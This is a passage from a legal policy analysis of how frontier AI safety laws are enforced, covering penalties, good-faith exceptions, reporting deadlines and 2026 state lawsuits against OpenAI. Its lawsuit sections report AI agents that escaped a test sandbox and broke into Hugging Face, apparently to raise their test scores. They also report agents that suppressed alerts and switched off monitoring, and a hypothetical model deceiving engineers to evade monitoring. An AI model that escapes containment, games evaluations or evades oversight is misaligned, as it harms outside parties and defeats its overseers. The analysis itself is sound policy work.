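Texas has a similar biometric law that only its attorney general can enforce, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The current version dates from 2009, but Texas did not bring its first case until February 2022. That case also concerned Facebook's face recognition, and Facebook's parent company, Meta, settled it in 2024 for $1.4 billion. Both settlements came to about $50 per state resident.

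The Texas case shows that public enforcement can recover as much as private suits when penalties are high and an attorney general decides to act. But Texas waited 13 years, and sued Meta a year after the Illinois settlement showed that such a case could succeed. Enforcement of California's broader consumer privacy law also started slowly. That law allows private suits only over data breaches and leaves other violations to officials. Officials could enforce it from July 2020 but announced their first settlement, $1.2 million from the cosmetics retailer Sephora, in August 2022.

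Delay would matter more for frontier AI, because a developer could release several new models before the first case ended. But the public cannot see whether a developer ran a test, whereas employees know when an employer scans their fingerprints and can easily find out whether there was a consent form. Illinois's experience therefore supports the claim that private plaintiffs act sooner, but it is weaker evidence on whether they would find serious violations of frontier AI laws.

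### The objections

*Before a disaster, few people have an injury to sue over.* Misusing a fingerprint wrongs the person it belongs to, but a promise to test a model for catastrophic risks protects everybody, so it is much harder to say whom a skipped test has wronged if no attack has followed. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Data Privacy Act* (2026), a bill about training AI on users' data, includes a private right of action, but for a duty owed to identifiable people.

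Federal courts would turn away most private parties who sued over violations, because plaintiffs must show that a violation concretely harmed them. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches to a list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court let 1,853 of them seek damages because the bureau had sent their false reports to businesses. It ruled that the other 6,332 had suffered no concrete harm and could not seek damages, even though the bureau had broken the law in their cases too.

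State courts do not have to follow this rule, as *Rosenbach* shows. A legislature could let any resident sue, but it should not copy the biometric law's damages. If each of Illinois's roughly 12.7 million residents could claim $1,000, one skipped test would cost a developer $12.7 billion. When no one has been injured, there is good reason to reject damages for each person, but a legislature could still let one plaintiff collect a fixed penalty for the public.

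*Lawyers would sue over paperwork to earn fees.* Many of the Illinois biometric cases were about fingerprint time clocks. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that each scan was a separate violation. White Castle estimated that it could owe about 9,500 workers more than $17 billion. It later settled for $9.4 million, but the threat of ruinous damages can make companies settle weak claims.

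In August 2024, Illinois limited each person to one recovery from a company that repeatedly collects the same biometric data in the same way. Under that limit, White Castle's 9,500 workers could have claimed between $9.5 million and $47.5 million in total for the collection of their fingerprints. The amendment kept private enforcement but removed its most extreme result. A frontier law could likewise define what counts as one violation, cap the total, and give developers a few weeks to correct a late or incomplete document. There are also only a few large frontier developers to sue, whereas thousands of employers use time clocks.

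Developers write their own safety promises, and the fear of lawsuits could make them promise less. A plaintiff would find it much harder to prove a violation of a framework that promises "appropriate testing" than of one that names a test and a passing score. Suits by attorneys general create the same incentive, but private suits would probably strengthen it because private lawyers are less likely to overlook a harmless mistake. Minimum standards for frameworks would reduce this problem. The FRONTIER Act would have a federal official set them, and New York's office could use its rulemaking power to ask for more detail. Without such standards, the risk of weaker promises seems the best argument against a broad private right of action.

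*Courts would read the same law differently.* In November 2024, two federal judges in Chicago ruled opposite ways, days apart, on whether an amendment to Illinois's biometric privacy law applied to existing cases. Frontier AI laws contain many phrases that courts could also dispute, such as "materially contribute" and "reasonable under the circumstances." A developer could face different rulings about the same model while waiting for an appeal.

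When only officials can sue, courts issue fewer conflicting rulings, mainly because they issue fewer rulings overall. Private suits took several disputes about the Illinois law to the state's highest court, while companies in Texas, where enforcement was left to officials, had few decisions to guide them for more than a decade. Conflicting rulings are a problem in the first years, but appeals courts can resolve them, and a regulator can prevent some of them by defining terms in advance.

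### Designs between public and private enforcement

A legislature can allow private suits but limit who can sue, when, over which violations and for what remedies.

**Private suits for injunctions only.** Under Title III of the Americans with Disabilities Act, disabled people can ask a court to order a business to become accessible, but they can't collect damages. A frontier AI law could similarly let private parties ask a court to order a developer to run a promised test or publish a missing report. This would correct the violation without giving plaintiffs a windfall. Lawyers could still sue to collect fees, however. The disability law makes losing businesses pay the plaintiff's legal costs, and plaintiffs filed more than 8,000 federal suits under Title III in 2024. A frontier AI law would also have to exclude competitors, who could profit from delaying a rival's release.

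**A law could allow private suits over only some violations.** New York's general consumer law already does this. According to Hinshaw's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment to the New York FAIR Business Practices* (2026), private parties can sue over deceptive practices, while only the attorney general can act against unfair and abusive ones. A frontier law could let customers sue over false safety statements and leave it to the state to act when a developer breaks its safety framework. False statements can at least mislead customers, but a developer could avoid these suits by saying less about its tests.

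A law could allow private suits only if the attorney general declines to act. California's Proposition 65, which requires warnings about toxic chemicals, lets any person sue in the public interest after giving prosecutors 60 days' notice, unless a prosecutor is already pursuing the violation. In cases about missing warnings, the plaintiff must first consult an expert and certify that the claim has merit. A successful plaintiff keeps a quarter of the penalty. This design leaves the attorney general in control of important cases and still provides a remedy when political caution or a lack of staff prevents action. The certificate of merit is important because the attorney general may also decline a case that is weak. In a case about a frontier model, however, a plaintiff would find it hard to certify merit without inside information.

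Under the federal False Claims Act, a private person can sue on the government's behalf when a company has defrauded it, and receive part of what the government recovers. The share is usually 15 to 25 percent if the Justice Department takes over the case and 25 to 30 percent if it does not. The complaint stays secret for at least 60 days while the department investigates. By the department's count, private persons filed 979 such suits in the 2024 fiscal year, and suits of this kind brought in more than $2.4 billion of the $2.9 billion it recovered under the act that year. The Supreme Court allows these suits in federal court because the plaintiff is pursuing the government's injury. The same reasoning answers the objection that private parties cannot sue over AI safety violations before a disaster because nobody has yet been injured.

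California lets workers sue on the state's behalf for labor law penalties, but a 2024 reform requires them to have personally suffered the violations they sue over. A frontier AI law could not copy that condition, because an engineer who discovers that a company skipped a safety test has not personally suffered the violation.

Letting private parties sue on the state's behalf fits frontier AI better than the other designs because it rewards the people most likely to know about a hidden violation. Keeping the suits secret for the first months would protect security details and trade secrets. A legislature could exclude trivial claims by limiting the suits to false statements, unreported incidents and broken promises in safety frameworks, and by letting the attorney general take over or dismiss them.

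Current penalties are too small for insiders' suits to work well. An insider who received a quarter of SB 53's $1 million maximum penalty would get $250,000. A senior AI researcher can earn that in much less than a year, and would risk their career by suing. If these suits raised the chance of being caught from one in four to one in two, the average penalty for skipping the test would rise from $250,000 to $500,000, while the developer in the earlier example gains about $13 million by skipping it. A quarter of the $100 million penalty in the earlier SB 1047 example would be $25 million, but that penalty would apply only after harm or an imminent threat.

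## How do the laws treat honest mistakes?

Developers sometimes break the law by accident. A company may publish a safety claim that proves false, misjudge how dangerous a model is, or miss a reporting deadline because two departments each thought the other had sent the report. If the law punishes such mistakes as heavily as lies, developers will tell the state and the public as little as they can. But a developer that lied can call the lie a mistake if the law excuses mistakes too easily.

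Whether a law punishes an honest mistake depends largely on the state of mind it requires. Some laws punish only knowing falsehoods, so the state must prove that the developer knew the statement was false. A negligence rule also covers a developer that honestly believed something false but had no good reason to. Under strict liability, a developer is liable even for a mistake that every sensible company would have made. A good-faith exception excuses a wrong statement or act if it was honest and reasonable at the time.

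### False statements

SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also bans large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement "made in good faith and ... reasonable under the circumstances." A statement must meet both conditions, so the exception would not protect an executive who sincerely repeats a safety claim that nobody has checked, because doing so is unreasonable. In effect, this is a negligence rule. The act does not assign the burden of proof, though courts often require a party relying on an exception to prove that it applies.

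The first version of New York's RAISE Act banned only statements and omissions that the developer knew were false or misleading. The amended version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's wording instead. The amendments weakened the act in most respects but made it stricter about careless statements.

The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, is the most lenient. Section 4(e) covers only knowingly inaccurate or misleading statements in the reports that developers publish when they release a model. It adds the same good-faith exception, which seems almost redundant, since a developer that knows a statement is wrong can hardly make it in good faith. The exception might protect a developer that knowingly leaves a vague impression to keep dangerous details secret.

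### Wrong judgments about risk

Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act punishes a developer merely for underestimating a risk. The attorney general can act only if the misjudgment led to a false statement or a breach of another duty. SB 1047 would have gone further, and its treatment of honest errors changed substantially between the first drafts and the final bill.

The April 2024 draft of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* required developers to decide before training whether they could make a "positive safety determination," meaning they could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability, such as enabling a mass-casualty weapon. A developer that made this determination was exempt from many of the bill's other duties, but it had to certify its reasons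 "under penalty of perjury."

An honest error is not perjury, because California's perjury law punishes willful falsehoods. But the law treats stating something without qualification, when the speaker does not know it to be true, the same as knowingly lying. So an engineer might reasonably have hesitated to swear to the limits of a model that did not exist yet.

The draft would have treated a developer that "makes a good faith error regarding a positive safety determination" as compliant on two conditions. The developer had to report the error to the state's Frontier Model Division within 30 days of finishing training, and it had to stop operating the model until it met the duties that applied to other models. The reporting deadline would have passed before many errors were discovered, because developers often test a model for weeks after training and users find more errors after its release.

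A developer also could not rely on an unreasonable determination. A determination was unreasonable if it overlooked a danger or a weakness in testing that certain standards bodies, or any other developer of a comparable model, had identified before the release. The draft did not require the other developer to have published its finding, so a company might have been held responsible for missing something that a competitor kept secret.

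In June 2024, legislators removed this whole mechanism, which they had renamed the "limited duty exemption," including its clause on good-faith errors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis of the bill, quotes the California Chamber of Commerce's objection that developers faced a catch-22, because they could not train a model before making the determination and could not make the determination without testing a trained model. The committee also saw little sense in exempting some models from a bill that presumed all models of that size to be risky.

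The perjury provision was removed in August, shortly before the Assembly passed the bill. The bill-tracking service LegiPlex records the vote as 48 to 16. The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have required the chief technology officer or a more senior officer to sign an unsworn statement of compliance and describe how they had verified it.

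The final bill sought to protect honest developers through a duty of reasonable care. Courts would have considered how good the developer's safety protocol was, how closely the developer followed it, how it compared with similar developers' protocols, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. A careful developer that misjudged the risks would usually have met this duty. But the bill's ban on unreasonably risky releases mentioned neither care nor knowledge, so the attorney general could have argued that even a careful developer had violated it.

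### Late reports and broken promises

The good-faith exceptions in California and New York cover only statements. A large developer that reports an incident late or breaks its own framework violates the law whatever the reason. Neither law tells courts to consider intent, but the attorney general may choose not to sue, and the penalty depends on the severity of the violation, so an honest mistake should draw a smaller penalty than a deliberate violation.

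Whether an incident report is late depends partly on when the reporting period starts. California gives developers 15 days from discovering the incident. New York gives them 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Gluck points out that this standard can require a report before anyone has confirmed harm.

Suppose that on June 1 a developer's engineers find strong signs that a model has deceived them to get around monitoring, in a way that greatly increases catastrophic risk. An investigation confirms this on June 20. In New York the report is due on June 4. In California the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on June 20 and has until July 5. The attorney general could argue that the deadline was June 16.

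New York's rule gives the state an earlier warning, but the first report will contain more errors. Both states let developers file an amended report when they learn more, and the good-faith exception should protect honest errors in the first report. Neither state starts the reporting deadline when a developer should have noticed an incident but didn't, so a company that monitors its models poorly may never face a deadline. Federal health privacy rules avoid this problem by treating a data breach as discovered on the day reasonable diligence would have revealed it.

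The FRONTIER Act also sets a reporting deadline of 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and it counts each day of a continuing violation separately. A developer that reports ten days late could be fined up to $10 million, even if the delay was an accident.

The European Union has a single standard for all these mistakes. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model only if it broke the rules "intentionally or negligently." For most other AI systems, Article 99 makes intent or negligence one factor in setting the fine, along with whether the company reported the violation itself and what it did to limit the harm. Negligence is not hard to establish. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a data protection case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company can be fined if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was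 unlawful, even if it did not realize this.

| Law or bill | When a false safety statement is a violation | Deadline for reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | If it also violates another state law | 72 hours from learning of the incident or forming a reasonable belief |
| RAISE Act, first version (replaced) | If the developer knew it was false or misleading | 72 hours from learning of the incident or forming a reasonable belief |
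| California SB 53 | Unless it was honest and reasonable | 15 days from discovery |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Unless it was honest and reasonable | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | If the developer knew it was inaccurate or misleading | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
| EU AI Act | Fine only for intent or negligence | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

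### A safety claim that proves wrong

A large developer releases a model on March 1. Its release report states that the model cannot give expert-level help with making a nerve agent, because a panel of chemists tried for two weeks and got nothing useful. On May 1, an outside laboratory gets that help by connecting the model to a chemistry database and breaking the task into small steps, though nobody has been hurt.

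The March claim was false, so the developer needs the good-faith exception under SB 53. The panel's work is evidence that the developer was honest. Whether the claim was reasonable depends on what the developer knew about the limits of its test. If its own staff had warned that real users would have databases that the panel lacked, the exception would probably not apply.

The developer would have been safer if it had written only that its chemists got no useful help in two weeks, a claim that is still true in May. But a narrow claim can mislead too. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about statements to investors, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false merely because it proves wrong, but it can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. A court could apply the same reasoning to a safety report that did not mention the missing database.

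SB 53 is weaker on what happens after May 1. The developer does not have to report the laboratory's finding as a critical safety incident, because it involved no injury and no deception by the model. The act does not expressly require the developer to correct its report on a model that has not changed. If the developer repeated the claim, it would no longer be acting in good faith, but it is unclear whether leaving the old report online counts as repeating it. The developer's framework may be more useful to the state. If the framework promises extra safeguards for any model with this ability, the developer must add them and cannot plead good faith if it fails to do so.

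The amended RAISE Act leads to the same results, except that New York's office could write a rule requiring corrections. The act's first version would not have punished a careless claim in March, but the attorney general could have argued that keeping the model available posed an unreasonable risk.

Under SB 1047, a court would have asked whether the developer tested with reasonable care. Its two-week panel would have looked careless if competitors routinely gave their testers databases, and careful if none did. By May the developer knew of the danger, so it could hardly have defended offering the model without new safeguards. The attorney general could have asked for an injunction, but the main penalty required harm or an imminent threat. The April draft's clause on good-faith errors would not have helped the developer, because training had ended before March 1 and the 30 days had run out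 by the end of March.

### Does forgiveness bring mistakes to light?

The best-known argument for forgiveness comes from aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

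The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a confidential reporting program. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA began collecting the reports and removing the names. The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation in another way, it will waive the fine or suspension for a pilot who sent NASA a report within 10 days. This applies only if the violation was inadvertent, did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and was the pilot's first in five years. The FAA can still put the violation on the pilot's record.

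NASA has received well over a million reports, many about errors that the FAA would probably never have discovered. Nobody knows how many of those reports pilots would have sent without the immunity. The program would also be hard to copy for frontier AI. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of large frontier developers, so removing a developer's name from a report often wouldn't hide its identity.

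The FAA's voluntary disclosure program is a better model because it applies to companies. An airline receives a letter of correction instead of a civil penalty if it reports its own inadvertent violation before the FAA learns of it, stops the violation immediately and carries out a satisfactory fix.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act excuse a false statement if it was honest and reasonable, even if the developer never admits the error. This makes developers less afraid to publish safety claims, but gives them little reason to reveal that an old claim was wrong.

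Good faith is also easy to assert and hard to disprove. To show that executives did not believe a claim, the state usually needs their messages or a witness. It is easier to judge whether the claim was reasonable, because experts can compare the developer's tests with those of other companies, but they need records of the tests to do so. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act would have made developers keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, for as long as the model was available plus five years. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act have no such rule. Restoring it would make the good-faith exception much harder to abuse and place little burden on honest developers.

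### The incentive to promise less

The exception for honest mistakes can cover a developer's false statements but not breaches of its own framework. An honest breach is therefore riskier for the developer than an honest false statement, which gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run 40 specific checks a year and, despite being careful, has a 2 percent chance of accidentally missing each one. The chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55 percent. If it promises only ten checks, the chance falls to 18 percent. The developer can therefore cut its legal risk by deleting 30 checks from the framework, without making any model safer. It may keep running those checks, but if it stopped when a competitor was about to launch, the attorney general could no longer sue.

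Current penalties are so small that the largest companies probably have little incentive to write vague frameworks, and business customers may prefer a developer that makes specific promises. Higher penalties would deter deliberate violations better but would also make vague frameworks more attractive.

SB 1047 required developers to state their commitments objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to check whether they had kept them. California's SB 53 requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" each topic. New York requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. Gluck thinks the change of verb may make no practical difference, but the words "in detail" give New York's attorney general an argument that a vague framework violates the act.

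### Cure periods and safe harbors

A *cure period* gives a violator time to fix a problem before the state can sue. Texas's general AI law, in force since January 2026, allows 60 days. Until 2023, California's consumer privacy law allowed 30 days. Attorney General Rob Bonta reported in July 2021 that 75 percent of notified businesses had complied within that time. Sephora did not, which led to its settlement with the state.

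Cure periods suit missing or incomplete documents, where a late correction is nearly as good as timely compliance. They work poorly for skipped safety tests, because the public has already been exposed to the risk by the time the state finds out. They also let a company ignore a rule until it receives a notice. The California and New York frontier laws have no general cure period. New York's rule on disclosure statements comes closest, because the daily penalty for false information depends on how long the developer leaves it uncorrected.

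A *safe harbor* protects a developer that meets stated conditions. SB 53 has a narrow one for developers that report incidents under a federal rule the state has recognized as equivalent. Texas's law has a broader one for companies that discover their own violations through testing, which gives them a reason to test.

A frontier law could combine this idea with the FAA's conditions. It could waive the penalty for an accidental breach of a framework if the developer found the breach itself, reported it within days, ran the missing test and had not had a similar breach in five years. A developer that accidentally tested an outdated version of its model would qualify, but one that skipped a test to beat a competitor would not. The state would still need access to internal records, because a developer might pretend that a deliberate omission was an accident. This safe harbor would make detailed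 promises less risky for careful developers, and the state would learn about missed tests that it now has little chance of discovering.

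## What have attorneys general done in court?

No court has yet applied the frontier laws' rules on false statements and broken promises. Attorneys general began suing OpenAI in 2026, but under older laws that apply to all kinds of businesses. Florida sued in June, eight more states in October, and California in November. Florida and the eight states accuse OpenAI of harming people who use ChatGPT. Only California's case is about a developer losing control of its models, one of the dangers the frontier laws address.

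### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI ran them in a *sandbox*, a computing environment meant to have no contact with outside systems, and had deliberately made them less likely to refuse to hack. Developers have good reason to do this, because testing a model that refuses to attack anything shows little about what it could do for a criminal who got around the refusals. But reducing refusals leaves the sandbox and the people watching it as the main protection for everyone else.

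The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The state alleges that about 700 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) took part over two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Hugging Face detected, contained and disclosed the intrusion. About a week later, on July 21, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

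OpenAI called the incident unprecedented, and many news outlets wrote that the models had gone rogue. The models were apparently looking for data that would raise their test scores. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objecting that OpenAI had directed the models to do this kind of task and given them the access for it. Her objection matters in court because it is hard to blame a company for an accident that nobody could have expected, but a developer that tells a system to find ways around barriers should expect it to try to get around its own.

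### California's two claims

Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month. On November 16 he filed a 31-page complaint in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. Bonta accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing advanced models without enough safeguards and monitoring to protect the public, according to his announcement of the suit, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). OpenAI disputes his account.

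The first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law. The state has to prove only that a business practice was unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law, such as a ban on entering computer systems without permission. Courts often decide whether a practice is unfair by weighing the harm it does against its usefulness. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, and the attorney general does not have to show that anyone believed the deception or lost money because of it.

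Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) also reports an allegation that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored obvious signs that its agents had escaped. A claim about such assurances resembles a false-statement case under SB 53, but it is easier to prove because the statement does not have to concern catastrophic risk and the Unfair Competition Law has no exception for honest and reasonable mistakes. OpenAI could reply that the legislature chose to excuse such mistakes in SB 53. That argument looks weak, because California courts distinguish conduct that a statute permits from conduct that it merely does not punish.

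The second claim is *public nuisance*, an old doctrine against activities that unreasonably interfere with the health, safety or property of a considerable number of people. A typical case is a factory whose fumes drift over a town. The state argues that unsafe testing endangers businesses, public institutions and internet users, and that the danger outweighs the tests' social value. The complaint mentions possible attacks on power grids, hospitals and banks, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

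Courts disagree about how far public nuisance law extends to modern industry. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies responsible for a public nuisance because they, or companies they had taken over, had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, ruling that nuisance law did not cover the making and selling of lawful products.

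California's case against OpenAI fits the doctrine better than either of these, because the harm came from OpenAI's own testing rather than from a product customers bought and used. OpenAI is in the position of the factory owner. Bonta's difficulty is that the July attack hit few organizations, so he has to persuade a judge that OpenAI's testing puts the wider public at risk.

### What California wants from the court

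Bonta is asking for penalties, an injunction, and the return of money that OpenAI gained through its alleged misconduct. The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of the roughly 80 incidents in the complaint as one violation, the two named defendants would together owe about $400,000, which is less than the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53.

A court could also count each misleading statement as a violation, which could make the total much higher. In a case about pelvic mesh implants, California courts counted roughly 240,000 misleading communications by Johnson & Johnson at $1,250 each, and the company had to pay $302 million. Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law therefore depend far more on how a judge counts violations than on the amount in the statute.

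The injunction would probably affect OpenAI more. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that it would force the company to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments. OpenAI can argue that an order is no longer necessary because it has already strengthened its safeguards. But the Associated Press reports that Bonta points to OpenAI's disclosure, months after the attack, that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and switched off monitoring.

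### Why Bonta did not rely on SB 53

Bonta apparently made no claim under SB 53 and is not known to have explained why, but the statute suggests two reasons. The act did not require OpenAI to report the attack, and Bonta could not have proved that OpenAI had broken its safety framework without internal records that he says the company withheld.

One possible claim under SB 53 did not depend on the attack. In September a watchdog group, the Midas Project, argued that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as a possible violation of the act. Proving that a document is missing is much easier than proving that a safeguard was too weak.

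Bonta may still bring such a claim. He announced that the state was also monitoring whether the rest of the AI industry complied with California law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). So his silence on SB 53 is good evidence that the act's incident rules are narrow, but weak evidence that OpenAI obeyed the act. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen the act.

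### The state's dependence on OpenAI for facts

According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents." IBTimes UK cautions that the company reported losses of control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some of the incidents look serious. The state alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

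The public knows little about most of the others. OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, according to Fortune's "OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents..." (October 2026). Bonta alleges that the company refused to give him details of the rest and answered his subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts," other public material, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. NPR reports that he also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

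OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company has published a detailed technical report and an independent one it commissioned, notified the organizations affected and strengthened its safeguards. He also said that OpenAI has engaged constructively with the attorney general and will continue to. This may all be true, but it does not address the complaint that OpenAI refused to answer questions about 79 incidents besides the attack it reported on.

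Suing gives the state a better way to get those answers. During *discovery*, when each side in a lawsuit must hand over evidence, Bonta's lawyers can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, and a judge can punish OpenAI for refusing. But discovery is slow, and the state had to draft its complaint without it. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward.

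The Iowa Attorney General's Office and the rest of a 15-state coalition wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on August 3. They assert that OpenAI's failure to make its products safe creates an imminent risk of substantial harm to their residents. Alabama then issued a subpoena with 16 requests, six of them copied almost word for word from the letter, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*.

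Alabama's requests included the names of everyone at the company who had raised a safety concern. Those people would be valuable witnesses, but engineers may stop putting warnings in writing if they expect their names to reach a state prosecutor and their employer to know it.

### Florida and the eight other states

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, was the first to sue OpenAI. He accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while hiding serious risks and suppressing warnings from its own staff (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). His June 1 complaint has ten counts and runs more than 80 pages. The legal theories include deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI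 and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). Florida is seeking an injunction, damages, OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct, and up to $10,000 per violation.

Victims normally bring negligence and strict liability claims themselves. By adding these claims, Florida has combined public enforcement with liability in one case. It must also prove more, because these claims require it to show that ChatGPT harmed people, whereas a deception claim can succeed on the company's statements alone.

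Florida, unlike California, is also suing Altman personally. Uthmeier alleges that Altman and the company ignored safety warnings from inside and outside OpenAI. Florida would generally have to show that Altman took part in any deception by OpenAI, or that he knew about it and had the authority to stop it, because running a company does not by itself make someone liable for its deceptions. Putting an executive's own money at risk might deter more than a penalty that a large company would hardly notice, but it might also lead executives to avoid written warnings so that nobody could later prove what they knew.

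The eight attorneys general who sued on October 14 similarly allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and coached people to kill themselves or hurt others, according to Tech Policy Press ("Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI", October 2026). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

These harms can be terrible for the people involved, but they fall outside the frontier laws' definition of catastrophic risk. The cases are therefore poor evidence of how states would handle a model that could help someone build a weapon. They do show that attorneys general from several states are willing to take a leading developer to court.

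| Case | Alleged harm | Main legal theories | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida v. OpenAI and Altman | Harm to ChatGPT users, including children | Deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, fraud, public nuisance | Complaint filed June 1, 2026 |
| Eight states v. OpenAI | Harm to ChatGPT users, including children | Deception about ChatGPT's safety, among others | Complaints filed October 14, 2026 |
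| California v. OpenAI | Loss of control of models during testing | Unfair competition, public nuisance | Complaint filed November 16, 2026 |

By early December 2026, no court was known to have decided whether OpenAI broke the law in any of these cases. In California, a defendant usually has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, and OpenAI may first ask the judge to dismiss the case.

### Do these lawsuits make AI policy?

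Neither the Unfair Competition Law nor nuisance doctrine specifies how secure a sandbox must be or how closely staff must watch a test. If Bonta wins, OpenAI will learn what the law required months or years after the tests took place. Critics of such broad doctrines can fairly object that this leaves policy to one elected official and one judge, who have not held hearings or consulted other developers. Strict containment rules could also slow the tests that reveal dangerous abilities, and a judge deciding one dispute is badly placed to weigh that drawback. Several states could win conflicting orders. The Oklahoma Supreme Court had similar worries when it refused to use nuisance law to set opioid policy.

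Bonta answers that the rule is old and applies equally to a car or a toy: "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards." General laws have always worked this way, because a legislature cannot foresee every dangerous activity. OpenAI also had more warning than the objection implies. It knew without a new statute that its systems should not break into another company's computers, and it had itself given written assurances about strict controls.

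OpenAI's complaint that Bonta has singled it out is weaker. Anthropic and Meta have both reported that their models broke into systems without permission, but a state has to start with one company, and the Hugging Face attack was the best-known case. Bonta said in September that he was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

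The objection about notice is therefore weak against the claims of deception and unauthorized access. It is much stronger against the claims of unfairness and nuisance, because those require a judge to decide how much risk is acceptable. A judge could reduce this problem by ordering OpenAI to keep the commitments it has already published, instead of inventing a standard for sandboxes.

A legislature could solve this problem more fully by writing the standard in advance. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, Branch (2026) asks Congress for legally enforceable rules because developers now decide for themselves how to test their models. Until such rules exist, California can often act only under general law against a developer that loses control of a model without injuring anyone.

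## How far can liability for harm make developers careful?

Private parties have filed more than a dozen suits against OpenAI, many claiming negligence and strict liability, as Florida does. These plaintiffs can sue without a frontier AI law or an attorney general, and any money they win makes carelessness more expensive. But as of early December 2026, no trial was known to have ended in a verdict against an AI developer over harm from a chatbot. The worst disasters could also cost more than any developer can pay.

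### What an injured person has to prove

Besides carelessness and causation, a negligence suit requires proof that the developer owed the plaintiff a duty of care. This is a problem for the water company in the earlier example, which never dealt with the developer. American courts generally expect people to avoid creating risks of physical harm to others, including strangers, but they are less willing to hold someone responsible for another person's crime. The water company would therefore stress that the developer itself released the model without the promised test.

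The developer could argue that the extortionist would have used a competitor's model if its own had refused. That argument gets stronger as more companies sell similar models, even if all of them have been careless.

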